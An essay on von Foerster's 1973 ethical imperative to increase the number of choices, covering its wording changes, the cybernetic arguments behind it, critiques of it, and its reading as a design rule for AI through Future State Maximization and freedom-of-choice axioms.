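# Von Foerster's ethical imperative to increase the number of choices, and its use as a rule for designing AI

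## What von Foerster said, and how he reworded it

In 1973 the physicist and cybernetician Heinz von Foerster (1911–2002) proposed a rule of conduct that he called the ethical imperative: "Act always so as to increase the number of choices." It does not specify a good to pursue, such as happiness or fairness, or forbid any particular act. Family therapists and design teachers have adopted the rule, and in 2020 four researchers offered a family of computer algorithms as an interpretation of it. How demanding the rule is depends on what counts as a choice, whose choices count and over how long a time, which von Foerster's sentence leaves open.

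### A physicist among the cyberneticians

Von Foerster came from Vienna, where in 1948 he published a short book that explained forgetting as a decay in the state of large molecules. He sailed to New York in February 1949, speaking hardly any English. The neuropsychiatrist Warren McCulloch had come across the book and invited him to a small meeting on circular causation in living and social systems, one of a series sponsored by the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation. The group included the mathematicians Norbert Wiener and John von Neumann and the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson. In an interview printed with his *Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics* (1991), von Foerster recalls that the chairman called his theory interesting and his delivery abominable, then made him editor of the proceedings so that he would learn English fast. He edited five volumes. In the preface to *Understanding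 Understanding* (2003), a collection of his essays, he says his main work at the time was on electron tubes at the University of Illinois. He directed the university's Biological Computer Laboratory from 1958 to 1975 and brought McCulloch and the British cyberneticians Gordon Pask and W. Ross Ashby there.

Cybernetics, the subject of the Macy meetings, is the study of systems that act, sense the result and adjust. A thermostat is the usual example. The heater warms the room, and a sensor detects the warmth and switches the heater off. Second-order cybernetics applies the same analysis to the person doing it. Von Foerster's example was brain science. It takes a brain to write a theory of the brain, so a complete theory has to account for the person who wrote it and how they came to write it. Someone who accepts this can no longer describe the world as if they were outside it.

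The third idea behind the maxim is constructivism, the view that people build what they know rather than simply receive it. Von Foerster held a strong form of this view, that "the environment as we perceive it is our invention". He cited an experiment in which listeners heard a recording of a single word on an endless loop. After 50 to 150 repetitions they clearly heard a different word, and some time later another, although the tape stayed the same. About 200 people reported 758 alternates for the word "cogitate", including "count to ten" and "marmalade". The experiment may not prove so sweeping a claim about the environment, since the listeners still agreed that there was a tape. But the maxim requires only the weaker claim that people help make the world they live in and must answer for what they make.

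### One line in Blacksburg

The maxim first appears at the end of a lecture to environmental designers at the Virginia Polytechnic Institute in Blacksburg, which von Foerster (1973) published as *On Constructing a Reality*. Nearly all of the lecture is about perception and nerve cells, but a closing part headed "Significance" has a few paragraphs on autonomy and responsibility. Von Foerster then asks what follows for ethics and aesthetics, and answers in two lines, the last before the acknowledgements. The first is the ethical imperative. The second, the aesthetical imperative, is "If you desire to see, learn how to act."

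In the founding text, von Foerster does not define a choice or give an example of an act that increases the number of choices. He also does not say whether the increase is measured against the number of choices before the act or the number there would have been had one done something else. The same act can increase choices by one measure and reduce them by the other. For example, a doctor who slows a disease leaves the patient with fewer choices than last year but more than the patient would have had without treatment.

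One copy of the lecture is dated 15 April 1973, and the 2003 collection dates it 17 April. The collection also includes "Cybernetics of Epistemology", a lecture von Foerster gave in Nuremberg about three weeks earlier, on 28 March, which covers much of the same ground. It has the same account of nerve cells and the same step from autonomy to responsibility, and he closes it by telling cyberneticians that they have a duty to help with the social and ethical problems of their time. But it doesn't include the imperative. He may have coined it in the weeks between the lectures, or he may have already had it and left it out. Either way, he could finish the argument without it, which is some reason to ask how closely the imperative and the argument are connected.

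### Advice to family therapists

Von Foerster returned to the maxim in Paris on 4 October 1990, in the opening address to an international conference on ethics and family therapy. A catalogue entry for von Foerster (1994), *Ethics and Second-order Cybernetics*, and the bibliographic page *Literature/1990/Foerster* both give this date. One copy of the address is dated 1991, and Pangaro's *Invitation to Recursioning*, an essay on teaching design with von Foerster's texts, dates it to 1973, the year of the Blacksburg lecture. The bibliographic page explains the confusion by noting that a French translation came out in 1991, in a volume edited by Yveline Rey and Bernard Prieur, and that the English text appeared only later.

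The organisers had chosen the title, "Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics", and von Foerster told his audience that he would never have dared to choose it. He thought that ethics should stay implicit in what a person says and does, and that talking about it turns into moralising. He therefore gave the maxim to a character in a fable, Ethics, who has two sisters, Metaphysics and Dialogics. Metaphysics looks after everyone who has to decide an undecidable question. The framework of such a question does not determine the answer, so whoever answers it is responsible for the answer. His examples include how the universe began and whether one is a part of the universe or apart from it. Metaphysics asks Ethics, her younger sister, what she should tell these people. Ethics replies that they should "always try to act so as to increase the number of choices".

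Just before this exchange, von Foerster tells a story that is the closest thing in the address to an illustration of the maxim. A friend of his grew up in Marrakesh, in a house on the street between the Jewish and the Arab quarters, and played with children from both. Von Foerster once asked him which side had been right, and the friend said both. When von Foerster objected that only one of them could have the truth, the friend answered that the problem was not truth but trust. If the story does illustrate the maxim, then the choices are at least partly ways of seeing things, and adding to them means leaving room for a view one does not share. Choices of this kind are harder to count than doors or roads.

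The wording had also changed. The 1973 sentence was a command to anyone who heard it, but by 1990 it had become advice, at two removes from the speaker. It also contained the word "try", so a person could follow it and still fail to increase the number of choices. There is no sign, though, that von Foerster had yet turned against the old version. In the interview that accompanies the address, Rey quotes the two imperatives in their 1973 form and asks how they relate to change, which is a therapist's daily work. Von Foerster does not correct the wording. He says that he is delighted and invents a therapeutic imperative on the spot to go with them: "If you want to be yourself, change!"

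### From "act always" to "I try to act"

For the 1995 meeting of the American Society for Cybernetics in Chicago, von Foerster drew up a six-page booklet of his sayings, *Anthology of Principles Propositions Theorems Roadsigns Definitions Postulates Aphorisms etc* (1995). The ethical imperative appears near the top, still as a command, in the wording of 1973. The online edition adds that "a preferred form" begins "I always act", and a footnote credits a reader, Horst Lehrheuer, with pointing out that von Foerster had changed the sentence in conversation with Bernhard Poerksen, who published several long interviews with him. The footnote gives the new sentence as "I always try to act so as to increase the number of choices." Since the footnote refers to a conversation published after 1995, the preferred form seems to be an editor's addition.

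Lehrheuer thought, without being sure, that the change was in Poerksen's *The Certainty of Uncertainty*. According to Andrew's (2004) review, that book appeared in German in 2001 and extends an earlier one that Poerksen wrote with von Foerster. *The Relation between Future State Maximization and von Foerster's Ethical Imperative* (Dodig-Crnkovic, 2020) gives a firmer reference, quoting page 37 of *Understanding Systems* (2002), a book of conversations between the two men. There von Foerster admits that he had not chosen his words very carefully, and says it would have been better to write: "Heinz, act always as to increase the number of choices." So there are two versions of the correction, one in which he reports what he tries to do and one in which he gives himself an order. In both, he no longer wanted to tell other people what to do, because he considered that a matter of morals, not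 ethics.

On the same page, von Foerster gives his plainest reason for the maxim, which the Open University quotes in its teaching material: "the more freedom one has, the more choices one has", and the better the chance that people will take responsibility for what they do. This helps clarify whose choices he meant, which the 1973 line leaves open. The rule applies only to von Foerster himself, but the choices he is supposed to increase include other people's, since they are the ones who are to become responsible. The Open University also reads the maxim this way, as a resolve not to limit what others can do. His reason also shows that he valued choices partly because he thought they encouraged responsibility. If more choices made people less willing to answer for their actions, this particular argument would count against the maxim.

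In other late conversations, von Foerster returns to the theme without citing the rule. In Pörksen (1998), *Die Naturgesetze können von uns geschrieben werden* ("The laws of nature can be written by us"), he complains that any law permits only one view of things and one correct way to behave. He had in mind the laws of Nazi Germany, which had made murder legal, and he wanted people to look for whoever wrote a law before they looked for the offender. He also describes a "trivial machine", which always returns the same output for the same input. He says that a child who is asked what two times two is may answer "Green!", and that adults find this intolerable and send the child to school until the answer is always the same.

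This is a vivid but questionable picture of choices decreasing. A child who has learned arithmetic gives fewer answers to that one question but can do many things they couldn't do before. Poerksen raises the similar case of a broken car, and suggests that turning it back into a trivial machine makes sense and perhaps even saves lives. Von Foerster agrees, but says that many other attempts to make nature and people predictable make less sense. He offers no rule for telling which attempts make sense. The last conversations keep to the same theme. The foreword *The Oroborous and the Glass Bead* introduces one of them under the title "In Each and Every Moment I Can Decide Who I Am", a sentence he had already used, almost word for word, at the end of the Nuremberg lecture.

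### A machine that does not know what a person wants

Artificial intelligence researchers later arrived at rules that resemble the maxim, mostly independently and for a practical reason. They wanted machines that help people, but a machine often lacks information about what the person wants.

As an example, a robot is in a hallway with a woman who uses a wheelchair and has trouble with keys. Four locked doors lead to four rooms. An agent is anything that chooses what to do based on what it senses, so both the woman and the robot are agents. The state is the situation at one moment, described fully enough to determine what can happen next and how likely it is. Here it includes where each of them is and which doors are locked. An action is a single move an agent can make in a state, such as turning a key. A policy is a rule that gives, for every state, the agent's action or the probability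 of each action. A reward is a number that scores each step, and the designer sets the robot to find the policy with the highest expected total reward.

The robot's reward should be high when the woman gets to the room she wants, but only she knows which room that is. The robot could use goal inference, which means watching her, estimating what she wants and helping her get it. Or it could unlock all four doors and let her go where she likes. Researchers usually measure this increase in choices in bits, where one bit is the information needed to decide between two equally likely answers. With one door open, she can reach one room and has log₂ 1 = 0 bits, while opening all four gives her log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

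Simple arithmetic shows when the second remedy is better. Suppose that being in the right room is worth 1 to her, that being in the wrong room is worth nothing, and that the effort of getting there under her own power reduces the benefit by *c*. A robot that guesses the right room with probability *p* and wheels her there achieves *p* on average. A robot that unlocks the doors achieves 1 − *c*, so unlocking is better whenever *c* is smaller than 1 − *p*. If the robot picks one of the four rooms at random, *p* is a quarter, and unlocking is better unless the effort takes away at least three quarters of the benefit. If the robot is right 95 times in a hundred, wheeling her is better once the effort takes away more than a twentieth. The case for widening a person's options is therefore strongest when the machine knows least about her.

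The explicit comparison with von Foerster came only in 2020, when Hannes Hornischer, Simon Plakolb, Georg Jäger and Manfred Füllsack published "Foresight Rather than Hindsight?" in *Constructivist Foundations*. They presented Future State Maximization as a computational interpretation of the ethical imperative. In this family of methods, an agent picks the action that leaves it the most possible future states. The journal printed replies alongside the paper. Rovenskaya and Strelkovskii (2020), in *Control and Behavior*, granted "an apparent similarity" between the two. Dodig-Crnkovic objected that counting future states leaves out the dialogue in which people work out which of the many choices are good.

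The hallway example supports her claim. Before the robot could count anything, somebody had to decide that it should count rooms, including the broom cupboard, and assume that nobody had locked the doors for a reason.

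## Why he thought cybernetics led to the maxim, and whether it does

Von Foerster gave two arguments that end in the maxim. The Blacksburg lecture of 1973 starts from nerve cells, and the Paris address of 1990 starts from questions that have no fixed answer. In both, he reasons that people are responsible for what they do because nothing outside them determines it. The number of choices appears only at the end of each argument, so the main question is whether the earlier steps support the maxim.

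### From nerve cells to "Reality = Community"

The argument that von Foerster put to the designers in Blacksburg has seven steps.

1. A nerve cell signals how much something stimulates it, and not what the stimulus is. A rod in the eye absorbs light and sets off electrical pulses further along. Stronger light changes the rate of the pulses, but nothing in them marks light as their cause.
2. The brain must therefore produce colours, sounds and objects itself. Von Foerster calls this computing, by which he means any operation that transforms or rearranges things or symbols, with or without numbers. Each layer of cells works on the output of other layers, so cognition is an endless series of computations on computations. The nervous system organises itself so that the result is a stable reality.
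3. This system closes on itself twice. Muscles move, the senses register the movement, and the nerve cells respond with more movement. Nerve cells also stimulate the pituitary gland, which on his account releases steroids that change how the junctions between nerve cells work. The system thus regulates its own regulation, and this is what he means by autonomy.
4. Autonomy implies responsibility. If I alone decide how I act, I am responsible for the act.
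5. So far each organism seems to live in a private world. A man in a bowler hat insists that he is the only reality and that he imagines everything else. But the figures he imagines resemble him, and each of them may insist on the same thing.
6. Whoever adopts the "principle of relativity" rejects a claim that holds for two parties separately but not for both together. People on Earth and people on Venus can each say that they live at the centre of the universe, until they meet. By the same principle neither the man nor anyone else can be the centre, and the relation between them takes that place. Von Foerster writes this as "Reality = Community".
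7. He asks what the consequences are for ethics and aesthetics, and gives the two imperatives.

The claim about nerve cells proves less than he wanted. He says a cell encodes "how much" at "this point on my body", but the location matters a great deal. Pulses in the optic nerve nearly always mean light and pulses in the auditory nerve nearly always mean sound, so the brain can recover much of the "what" from which nerve carries the pulses.

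One of his own examples also works against him, because it shows that a brain can compute its reality and still get it right. He describes a row of light receptors above a row of nerve cells. Each cell receives two excitatory signals from the receptor directly above it and one inhibitory signal from each of the two receptors beside that one. In even light these cancel (2 − 1 − 1 = 0) and the cell does not fire. At the edge of a shadow, the cell under the last lit receptor loses one of its inhibitory signals (2 − 1 = 1) and fires. The network has computed an edge exactly where the obstruction ends.

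The maxim depends little on this and more on the step from autonomy to responsibility. Von Foerster stipulates autonomy "for every living organism", which includes the cat in his lecture that learned to press a lever for food, which worked only while a certain tone sounded. The cat has a doubly closed nervous system if anything does, yet nobody holds it responsible for pressing the lever. Responsibility must require something more, perhaps the ability to consider alternatives and give reasons. His premise that I am "the only one who decides" is also stronger than the claim that I regulate myself. A person who acts on a lie or under a threat still regulates their own movements, but someone else has had a large part in the decision.

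Still, most people will accept without any neurophysiology that adults are responsible for much of what they do. It doesn't follow that adults should have more choices. A driver who turns left at a fork is responsible for that turn. Adding a third road would not make the driver more responsible, and the driver's responsibility is not a reason to build one.

The bowler hat argument doesn't close the gap. Von Foerster says that the principle of relativity isn't logically necessary and can't be proved true or false. One is free to reject it and remain the centre of the universe, with a monologue for a language. His argument therefore depends on a decision to accept the principle, and he knows it. Accepting that other people are as real as oneself may be a reason to respect them, but there are many ways to do so, such as telling them the truth, relieving their pain or keeping promises to them,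 and some of these reduce the number of choices. If I promise to drive a friend to hospital on Saturday morning, I give up everything else I might have done then, and under a rule that counted only my choices I should never promise anything. The promise does let my friend plan the day. But to decide whether it was a good promise, most people would start by asking what it did for the friend, not by counting choices.

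The principle of relativity may help settle whose choices to increase, but it does not explain why we should increase choices in the first place. In his 1995 booklet, von Foerster restates it for two parties, A and B, as a rule to reject any hypothesis that holds for each separately but fails for both together. He is writing about hypotheses, but we can try the principle on rules by analogy. "Increase your own choices" works for one driver looking for a parking space but fails for two who want the same one. Anyone who already cares about choices would then have a reason not to care only about their own.

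Von Foerster gives better support for the other imperative of 1973, "If you desire to see, learn how to act". He describes patients who had lost a large part of their field of vision through brain injuries, did not notice the loss, and after some weeks began to lose control of an arm or a leg. Therapists blindfolded them for a month or two, until they learned to guide their movements by sensing their own posture. He concludes that perception emerges through movement, and the example of the cat at the lever fits the same pattern. One may dispute this conclusion, but the lecture contains evidence for it. The lecture contains no comparable case of someone who acts better, or treats others better, because there are more choices.

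### Questions that nobody has settled in advance

In his 1990 Paris talk, von Foerster hardly mentions nerve cells and begins instead with the difference between decidable and undecidable questions. Whether 3,396,714 is divisible by 2 is decidable, and it would take no longer to answer if the number had seven million digits. Fermat's last theorem and Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, are much harder. Nobody had settled either one at the time (Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's theorem a few years later), but von Foerster counted both as decidable because he thought the rules of arithmetic already determined the answers and mathematicians only had to find a way to reach them.

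Nothing, not even logic, compels a particular answer to an undecidable question. Von Foerster therefore proposes what he calls his metaphysical postulate: "Only those questions that are in principle undecidable, we can decide." The apparent paradox arises because "decide" has two senses here. A person can only work out the answer if the framework yields one, but otherwise has to choose and is free to do so. He calls choice, rather than chance, the opposite of necessity.

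Freedom brings responsibility, which some people welcome and others find unbearable. Von Foerster describes three ways people escape responsibility. In a hierarchy, everyone can say they were told to do what they did. Politicians say, like Pontius Pilate, that they have no choice. The third way is objectivity, the requirement that observers leave their own properties out of what they describe. He thinks this turns the observer into a copying machine, which nobody would blame. He traces all three to how a person has answered one undecidable question, whether they are apart from the universe or a part of it. People who think they are apart from it believe they discover its rules, while those who think they are a part of it believe they help invent them. He was struck that neither group realised they had decided the question.

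At this point von Foerster tells the fable of Metaphysics and Ethics, which contains the maxim. In 1973 he had at least called the maxim a consequence, but in the fable Ethics recommends it without giving a reason. In *Undeciding the Decidable*, the fullest critical treatment of the address, Ben Sweeting remarks that the address makes its main arguments through rhetoric, which makes them hard to build on or contest precisely.

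Von Foerster borrowed the word "undecidable" from mathematical logic, where an undecidable question may leave us no freedom to choose the answer. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms of the usual kind, if it is rich enough for arithmetic, leaves some statements that it can neither prove nor refute. Von Foerster cites this result, but it undermines his confidence that a path to the answer must exist for a problem like Goldbach's. His 1995 list of undecidables includes both the question of how the universe came into being and the halting problem, which is to tell, for any computer program and input, whether the program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can do this for all of them. Yet each program either stops or runs for ever on a given input, and nobody is free to choose which.

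Sweeting finds a better model in geometry. The angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees if one accepts Euclid's postulate about parallel lines, and to something else in geometries without it. A geometer chooses between these frameworks, though schoolchildren usually learn only one and don't notice the choice. This model also better explains why the question of the universe's origin is undecidable. In Paris von Foerster had said it was undecidable because nobody was there to watch, which suggests that the problem is missing evidence. When Albert Müller and Karl Müller later suggested in an interview that astrophysicists could now decide the question by observation, he replied that they could do so once they had agreed to play the game called astrophysics, with its telescopes and spectroscopy. The undecidable question was which game to play. Sweeting concludes that undecidability concerns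 what someone means by asking a question, and that no discovery could remove it.

On this reading the claim is more defensible, but it is easy to apply too widely. Von Foerster says that nobody can know whether a certain murderer was insane, and that an expert who pronounces on it is responsible for the pronouncement. That is plausible, because "insane" depends on a legal or medical standard that people could have written differently. It is much less plausible to say that nobody can know whether the accused fired the gun. One can refuse to rely on forensic evidence, but it is hard to see what other method would answer that question as well.

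The most serious difficulty is in the step from von Foerster's view of freedom to the maxim. To support that view, he quotes the philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, for whom each human being is "the novelist of himself" and cannot escape choosing. In this sense, a prisoner is as free as a prime minister and has the same undecidable questions to answer. Freedom of this kind cannot be increased, so the maxim, which tells us to increase the number of choices, must concern a different kind of choice. Sweeting would repair this by taking "choices" to mean acts of choosing instead of the things chosen, but that changes what the maxim requires.

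### "Thou shalt" and "I shall"

Von Foerster derives his distinction between morals and ethics from the same choice between seeing oneself as apart from the universe and as a part of it. An independent observer can tell others how to behave ("Thou shalt"), while a participant can only tell themselves ("I shall"). He cared about this distinction increasingly as he grew older. In February 2000, afraid that he would not live to finish the book he was writing with Monika Bröcker, he sent her a letter with the points he thought most important. The letter appears at the front of *Teil der Welt* ("Part of the World"; von Foerster and Bröcker, 2002). In it, he writes that ethics and morals must be separated once and for all. Moral rules, he says, always address someone else, as the Ten Commandments do, and do not apply to the authorities who lay them down. He explains the first feature by the wish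 for protection, since people who live among murderers will soon want a rule against murder. He traces the second to the attempt to enforce rules by threatening punishment.

This definition is weak because a rule made for others can also bind the people who make it. When villagers agree not to foul the well, each of them applies the rule to themselves as well as to the others, and in many countries a legislator who breaks the law can go to prison. The definition does fit the Ten Commandments and the decrees of tyrants, and its author had lived under the Nazis. There is also a real difference between adopting a rule for yourself and imposing it on others. Somebody may resolve to give away half their income without thinking they are entitled to demand the same of their neighbours.

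The 1973 wording was a moral rule by von Foerster's own test, which is why he came to regret it. Reworded in the first person, the maxim becomes his own resolution and no longer needs a proof. But it also no longer gives other people a reason to do anything, and it is awkward to write into a machine's specification.

Von Foerster cited Ludwig Wittgenstein in support of his view that ethics should stay implicit. Wittgenstein wrote in the *Tractatus* that ethics cannot be put into words. He also observed that anyone who hears "Thou shalt" first thinks, "And what if I do not do it?" The rule makes people look for the punishment, whereas any ethical reward or punishment must lie in the action itself. Von Foerster says that he first became clear about this by accident. The family therapist Mony Elkaïm had invited him to speak about constructivism in a New York hospital and, before he could begin,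 asked what he was working on. He heard himself say that he was trying to master his language so that ethics would be implicit in all his conversations. The audience laughed and asked what he meant, and he admits that he did not know either. Later he compared it to a short poem by Goethe that mentions only quiet hilltops and silent birds but conveys much more.

Von Foerster himself raised an obvious objection. In an imaginary dialogue he wrote for the book, Bröcker complains that he has delivered a fine moral sermon and once again not said a word about ethics, then accuses him of hiding behind a quotation from Wittgenstein. The maxim makes his position worse, because it puts ethics into words, and in the imperative. At best it is a reminder for somebody who already has the attitude. The sociologist Werner Vogd, in *Selbst- und Weltverhältnisse* ("Relations to Self and World", 2018), gives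 a more interesting reason for keeping quiet about ethics. Once someone has turned an ethical outlook into a set of reasons that leaves only one answer, there is nothing left to choose, and what von Foerster liked to call a dance becomes a mechanical movement. If Vogd is right, a procedure that computed the act with the most choices would follow the maxim's wording but defeat its purpose. This raises a serious doubt about any computational reading, including the one by Hornischer and colleagues.

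### An attitude that one selects

Hornischer and colleagues also quote von Foerster as saying that the ethics is an attitude one selects, not a necessary consequence, which ought to settle what he himself took the argument to prove. They consider the link between his theory and the imperative vague. In *Blinde Flecken* ("Blind Spots"), Berendes (2019) quotes a similar remark from the conversations with Poerksen, where von Foerster says he would rather speak of an ethical attitude than of a theory, because an attitude shapes how a person behaves towards the whole world.

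His own account of undecidable questions practically requires him to say this, so it is more than modesty. If somebody could derive the maxim from the workings of the nervous system, whether to adopt it would be a decidable question, already answered by the framework. Anyone who followed the maxim could then say "I have no choice", and would not be responsible for following it. So the "consequences" of 1973 cannot be logical ones, though the audience in Blacksburg may have thought they were.

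The admission means that accepting the theory gives people no special reason to adopt the maxim. A constructivist could just as legitimately select "Act always so as to reduce pain". Someone who believes that the world is out there to be discovered, and that von Foerster was wrong about nearly everything, could still try to increase the number of choices. But selecting an attitude need not be arbitrary. People weigh reasons for and against things they can't prove, and the maxim can be judged by how good the reasons for it are.

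### What a better argument would have to assume

The best material for a repair is the reason von Foerster gave Poerksen, which the Open University's *Managing complexity* quotes, that more choices make people likelier to take responsibility. In Paris he had argued from choice to responsibility. Here he treats responsibility as the aim and choices as a means to it, and that is the direction the maxim needs. Three premises then do the work:

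- It is good that people take responsibility for what they do.
- They are more likely to do so when they have more choices.
- Other people count as I do.

If all three are true, I have a reason to increase other people's choices as well as my own. In a comment that Berendes quotes, von Foerster likewise says that one should not restrict what another person does, and that it would be good to enlarge that person's freedom and the community's.

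The premise that responsibility is good is a value judgement that physiology can't establish, but few people would reject it. The premise about other people is roughly what someone accepts in adopting the principle of relativity. The problem is the premise in between, an empirical claim for which von Foerster gives no evidence. His Paris address even contains some evidence against it. He says there that some people find responsibility an unbearable burden and have built entire institutions to escape it. If so, people given more freedom might just do more to escape responsibility.

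Even if the claim is broadly true, it doesn't support "always increase". An official might be ordered to evict a family and be able to refuse only by losing his livelihood. If he says he has no choice, one may half believe him. One tolerable alternative, such as a transfer to another department, would remove that excuse. A tenth would add almost nothing to his responsibility, and may give him a new excuse, since he could say that the rules were confusing. The repaired argument is therefore a good reason to make sure that everyone has a real alternative, but gives little reason to add more after that.

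Vogd defends the maxim differently. He argues that for someone who has given up fixed rules and final authorities, the only ethical postulate left is one that names the conditions of freedom itself, and that von Foerster's maxim does this. He adds von Foerster's remark that taking away freedom is the exact opposite of what makes living with other people possible and enjoyable. This defence has the advantage of needing no psychology, since anyone who thinks that people must answer the great questions for themselves has a reason to protect whatever allows them to. But a condition only has to be met, not endlessly increased. Conversation requires air, for example, but adding more air to the room does not keep improving it. Like the argument from responsibility, Vogd's defence supports guaranteeing a minimum of freedom more clearly than it supports increasing freedom without end.

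### Responsible to whom?

Sweeting doubts that it is enough for each person to take responsibility, which both the original arguments and the repair assume. He starts with the division between decidable questions, for which nobody is responsible, and undecidable ones, for which somebody is. In working life the two overlap. A professional who works under a code of practice is not responsible for the code's contents, but is responsible for following it correctly. A colleague on the committee that drafts the code has to decide whom it will protect and which values come first, and is responsible for those decisions. Either can also refuse, by leaving the profession or resigning from the committee. In Montreal the police, who had no right to strike, protested about their pensions by wearing brightly coloured trousers to work, and so made their own decision about a question the dress code had settled.

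Sweeting's main objection is that a person can avoid responsibility by claiming all of it. Someone says that these are my facts, and I alone answer for them, or "that may be your ethics, but this is mine". Although this sounds like the opposite of Pontius Pilate, the speaker no longer answers to people who could ask for an explanation, and Sweeting regards this as another way of being apart from the world. He thinks that von Foerster's "I shall", together with the advice to keep ethics implicit, makes this easier, and that the approach is of limited help where there is conflict or inequality or where people have to act together.

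Von Foerster did consider other people. In the last part of the Paris address, on Dialogics, the third sister, he says that language is the root of conscience when it reaches out to someone else, and he suggests that Descartes should have written "I think, therefore we are." But a conversation makes someone answerable only if the other party can object and the objection can affect the decision. Suppose a housing official follows the maxim in its first-person form and resolves to increase the number of choices his tenants have. He converts the laundry room, which the tenants wanted to keep, into a fourth type of flat. He can say sincerely that he acted on his own ethics and takes full responsibility, and his decision stands unless there is a complaints panel or a superior who can overrule him. Von Foerster counted hierarchies among the devices people use to escape responsibility, but they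 are also among the few means tenants have of holding an official to it.

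## Deciding what counts as a choice, and whether more is better

Von Foerster never defined a choice, so a designer who adopts his maxim has to decide what to count. On the broadest reading, a choice is any option a person has, good or bad. Pangaro, who knew von Foerster, reports that he meant only alternatives that suit a person's aims. Sweeting would count acts of choosing instead of the things chosen.

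### Ten more cars, a train or a meeting

Suppose Lena has to be at her office by nine and can only get there in a blue car her employer lends her. The employer can afford one improvement. It could lend her ten more cars of the same model, each in a different colour. It could buy her a season ticket for a train that arrives at half past eight. Or it could let the staff meet in working hours to decide whether anybody needs to be there by nine.

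If every option counts, the cars are best, because Lena would have eleven ways to get to work, while with the train ticket she would have only two. If only alternatives that suit her aims count, the train ticket is best, because it would get her to work when snow closes the road or she is too tired to drive, and ten more cars in other colours would not. If acts of choosing count, the employer should hold the meeting, because Lena would then help decide a rule that she has so far only obeyed.

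Pangaro writes that von Foerster told him in 1998 that he disliked the word "options" because it suggested a large number of arbitrary variations. Von Foerster wanted "a thoughtful set of viable alternatives", each of them a way to act effectively given our goals. Pangaro therefore treats "increase the number of options" as a misquotation. A later birthday tribute, *Happy 105th Birthday, Heinz!*, adds that the alternatives should also be appropriate to the current context. This is Pangaro's account of a private conversation, published more than a decade afterwards, and von Foerster's published versions of the maxim mention only "the number of choices". Still, nobody seems to have reported him saying the opposite.

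This reading creates a difficulty for anyone building a machine. The robot in the hallway unlocked all four doors because it lacked information about which room the woman wanted. If it may count only rooms that suit her aims, it needs some information about those aims. A rough idea of what people want from rooms would be enough to leave out the broom cupboard, but the less information the robot has, the closer its list comes to including everything.

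Arbitrary variations may also matter more than von Foerster thought. *On the advantages and disadvantages of choice* (Misuraca, Nixon and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which schoolchildren played a computer game that taught arithmetic. Some chose and named their spaceship, while the experimenters made these decisions for the others. The children who chose were more motivated, learned more arithmetic and preferred harder problems afterwards, even though a spaceship's name is not a path to effective action in arithmetic. Lena might likewise enjoy choosing a colour in the morning, but probably not enough to justify having ten cars.

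Sweeting is interested in what has already settled a question before anyone asks it. Under the nine o'clock rule, the question of when Lena must leave home has a correct answer. The meeting reopens the rule, a process he calls "undeciding the decidable". If the staff voted to keep it, Lena would have the same blue car and the same deadline as before. She would have no new options, but on Sweeting's reading choice would still have increased, because she and her colleagues would now be responsible for the rule. He also prefers this reading because new possibilities use up the earth's finite resources, as ten extra cars for one commuter would.

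An obvious worry is that acts of choosing are easy to multiply, as when a website asks for consent to cookies on every page. Sweeting need not count these, since the requests leave the website's terms unchanged. It is harder to say where reopening should stop. After discussing the working hours, the staff could discuss whether they need an office, and then whether the firm should exist. Sweeting accepts that nobody can keep stepping back while there is something to be done, and says his proposal is no excuse for delay, but he gives no rule for when to stop and no way to measure the increase in choices. Formal work on freedom of choice has mostly compared sets of options rather than acts of choosing.

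### Why three mild assumptions lead to counting

Suppose a designer wants to compare two sets of options without asking what anybody likes. The economists Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed how little room this leaves. Write A ≿ B if set A offers at least as much freedom of choice as set B, A ≻ B if it offers more, and A ∼ B if the two offer the same amount. Pattanaik and Xu assumed three axioms:

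- Indifference between no-choice situations: {x} ∼ {y} for any options x and y. Someone with a single option has no choice, whatever the option is.
- Strict monotonicity: {x, y} ≻ {y} whenever x and y are different. Two options offer more freedom than one.
- Independence: if x is in neither A nor B, then A ≿ B exactly when A ∪ {x} ≿ B ∪ {x}. Adding the same new option to both sets does not change how they compare.

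They also assumed that the ranking is transitive, so that if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C. The only ranking of finite sets that meets all these conditions is the one in which A ≿ B exactly when |A| ≥ |B|, where |A| is the number of options in A.

The proof works by replacing options one at a time. Since {a} ∼ {b}, independence lets us add the same further options to both sides, which gives {a, c, d} ∼ {b, c, d}. Replacing one option with a new one therefore never changes how much freedom a set offers. A series of such replacements turns any set into any other set of the same size, so all sets of the same size rank equally. To compare sets of different sizes, we start from {a, b} ≻ {b} and add the same options to both sides, which gives {a, b, c, d} ≻ {b, c, d}. Every extra option adds freedom, so the larger set always ranks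 higher.

A commuter who can only take a train has as much freedom of choice as one who can only take a blue car, since neither has anything to choose. By independence, adding a red car to both sets keeps them equal, so {train, red car} ∼ {blue car, red car}. But it seems obvious that the commuter with the train now has more freedom of choice. Pattanaik and Xu used this example themselves. According to van Hees (2004), in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, they regarded their theorem as a kind of impossibility result. They thought that counting was naive, so at least one axiom had to be dropped, and they suspected independence because it does not allow for the fact that a red car adds a good deal to a train and very little to a blue car.

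The theorem also assumes a given list of options. Schmidt (2025), in *Do we have too much choice?*, imagines César, who can have a bottle of red or a bottle of white, and Tatiana, who can choose a bottle from either of two large wine cellars. If we list Tatiana's options as "cellar one" and "cellar two", each of them has two. Schmidt proposes dividing options in the same way for both people, in this case by bottles. That is sensible, but it does not tell us how finely to divide them. Lena's employer could list "car" as a single option, and then ten more colours would add nothing and counting would favour the train, but somebody would have had to decide that colour does not matter. And if Lena may set off at any moment between seven and eight, she has infinitely many options, so we cannot count them.

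### What an option is worth

The economist Amartya Sen objected to the axiom about single options. He imagined being allowed to go home from his office only by hopping on one leg, or only by walking. Under the axiom he is equally free in both cases, which he found absurd because he would much rather walk. A similar case counts against monotonicity, because someone who can already walk home gains little or nothing from permission to hop. Sen concluded that we cannot judge how free people are without considering what they prefer.

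If we fully accept his view, the number of options stops mattering. Suppose a set of options is worth exactly as much as the best option in it. If Lena likes the train best, she loses nothing when her employer takes away every car. The maxim would become a rule to give people what they most want, and a machine could follow it by correctly guessing what that is and leaving them no alternative.

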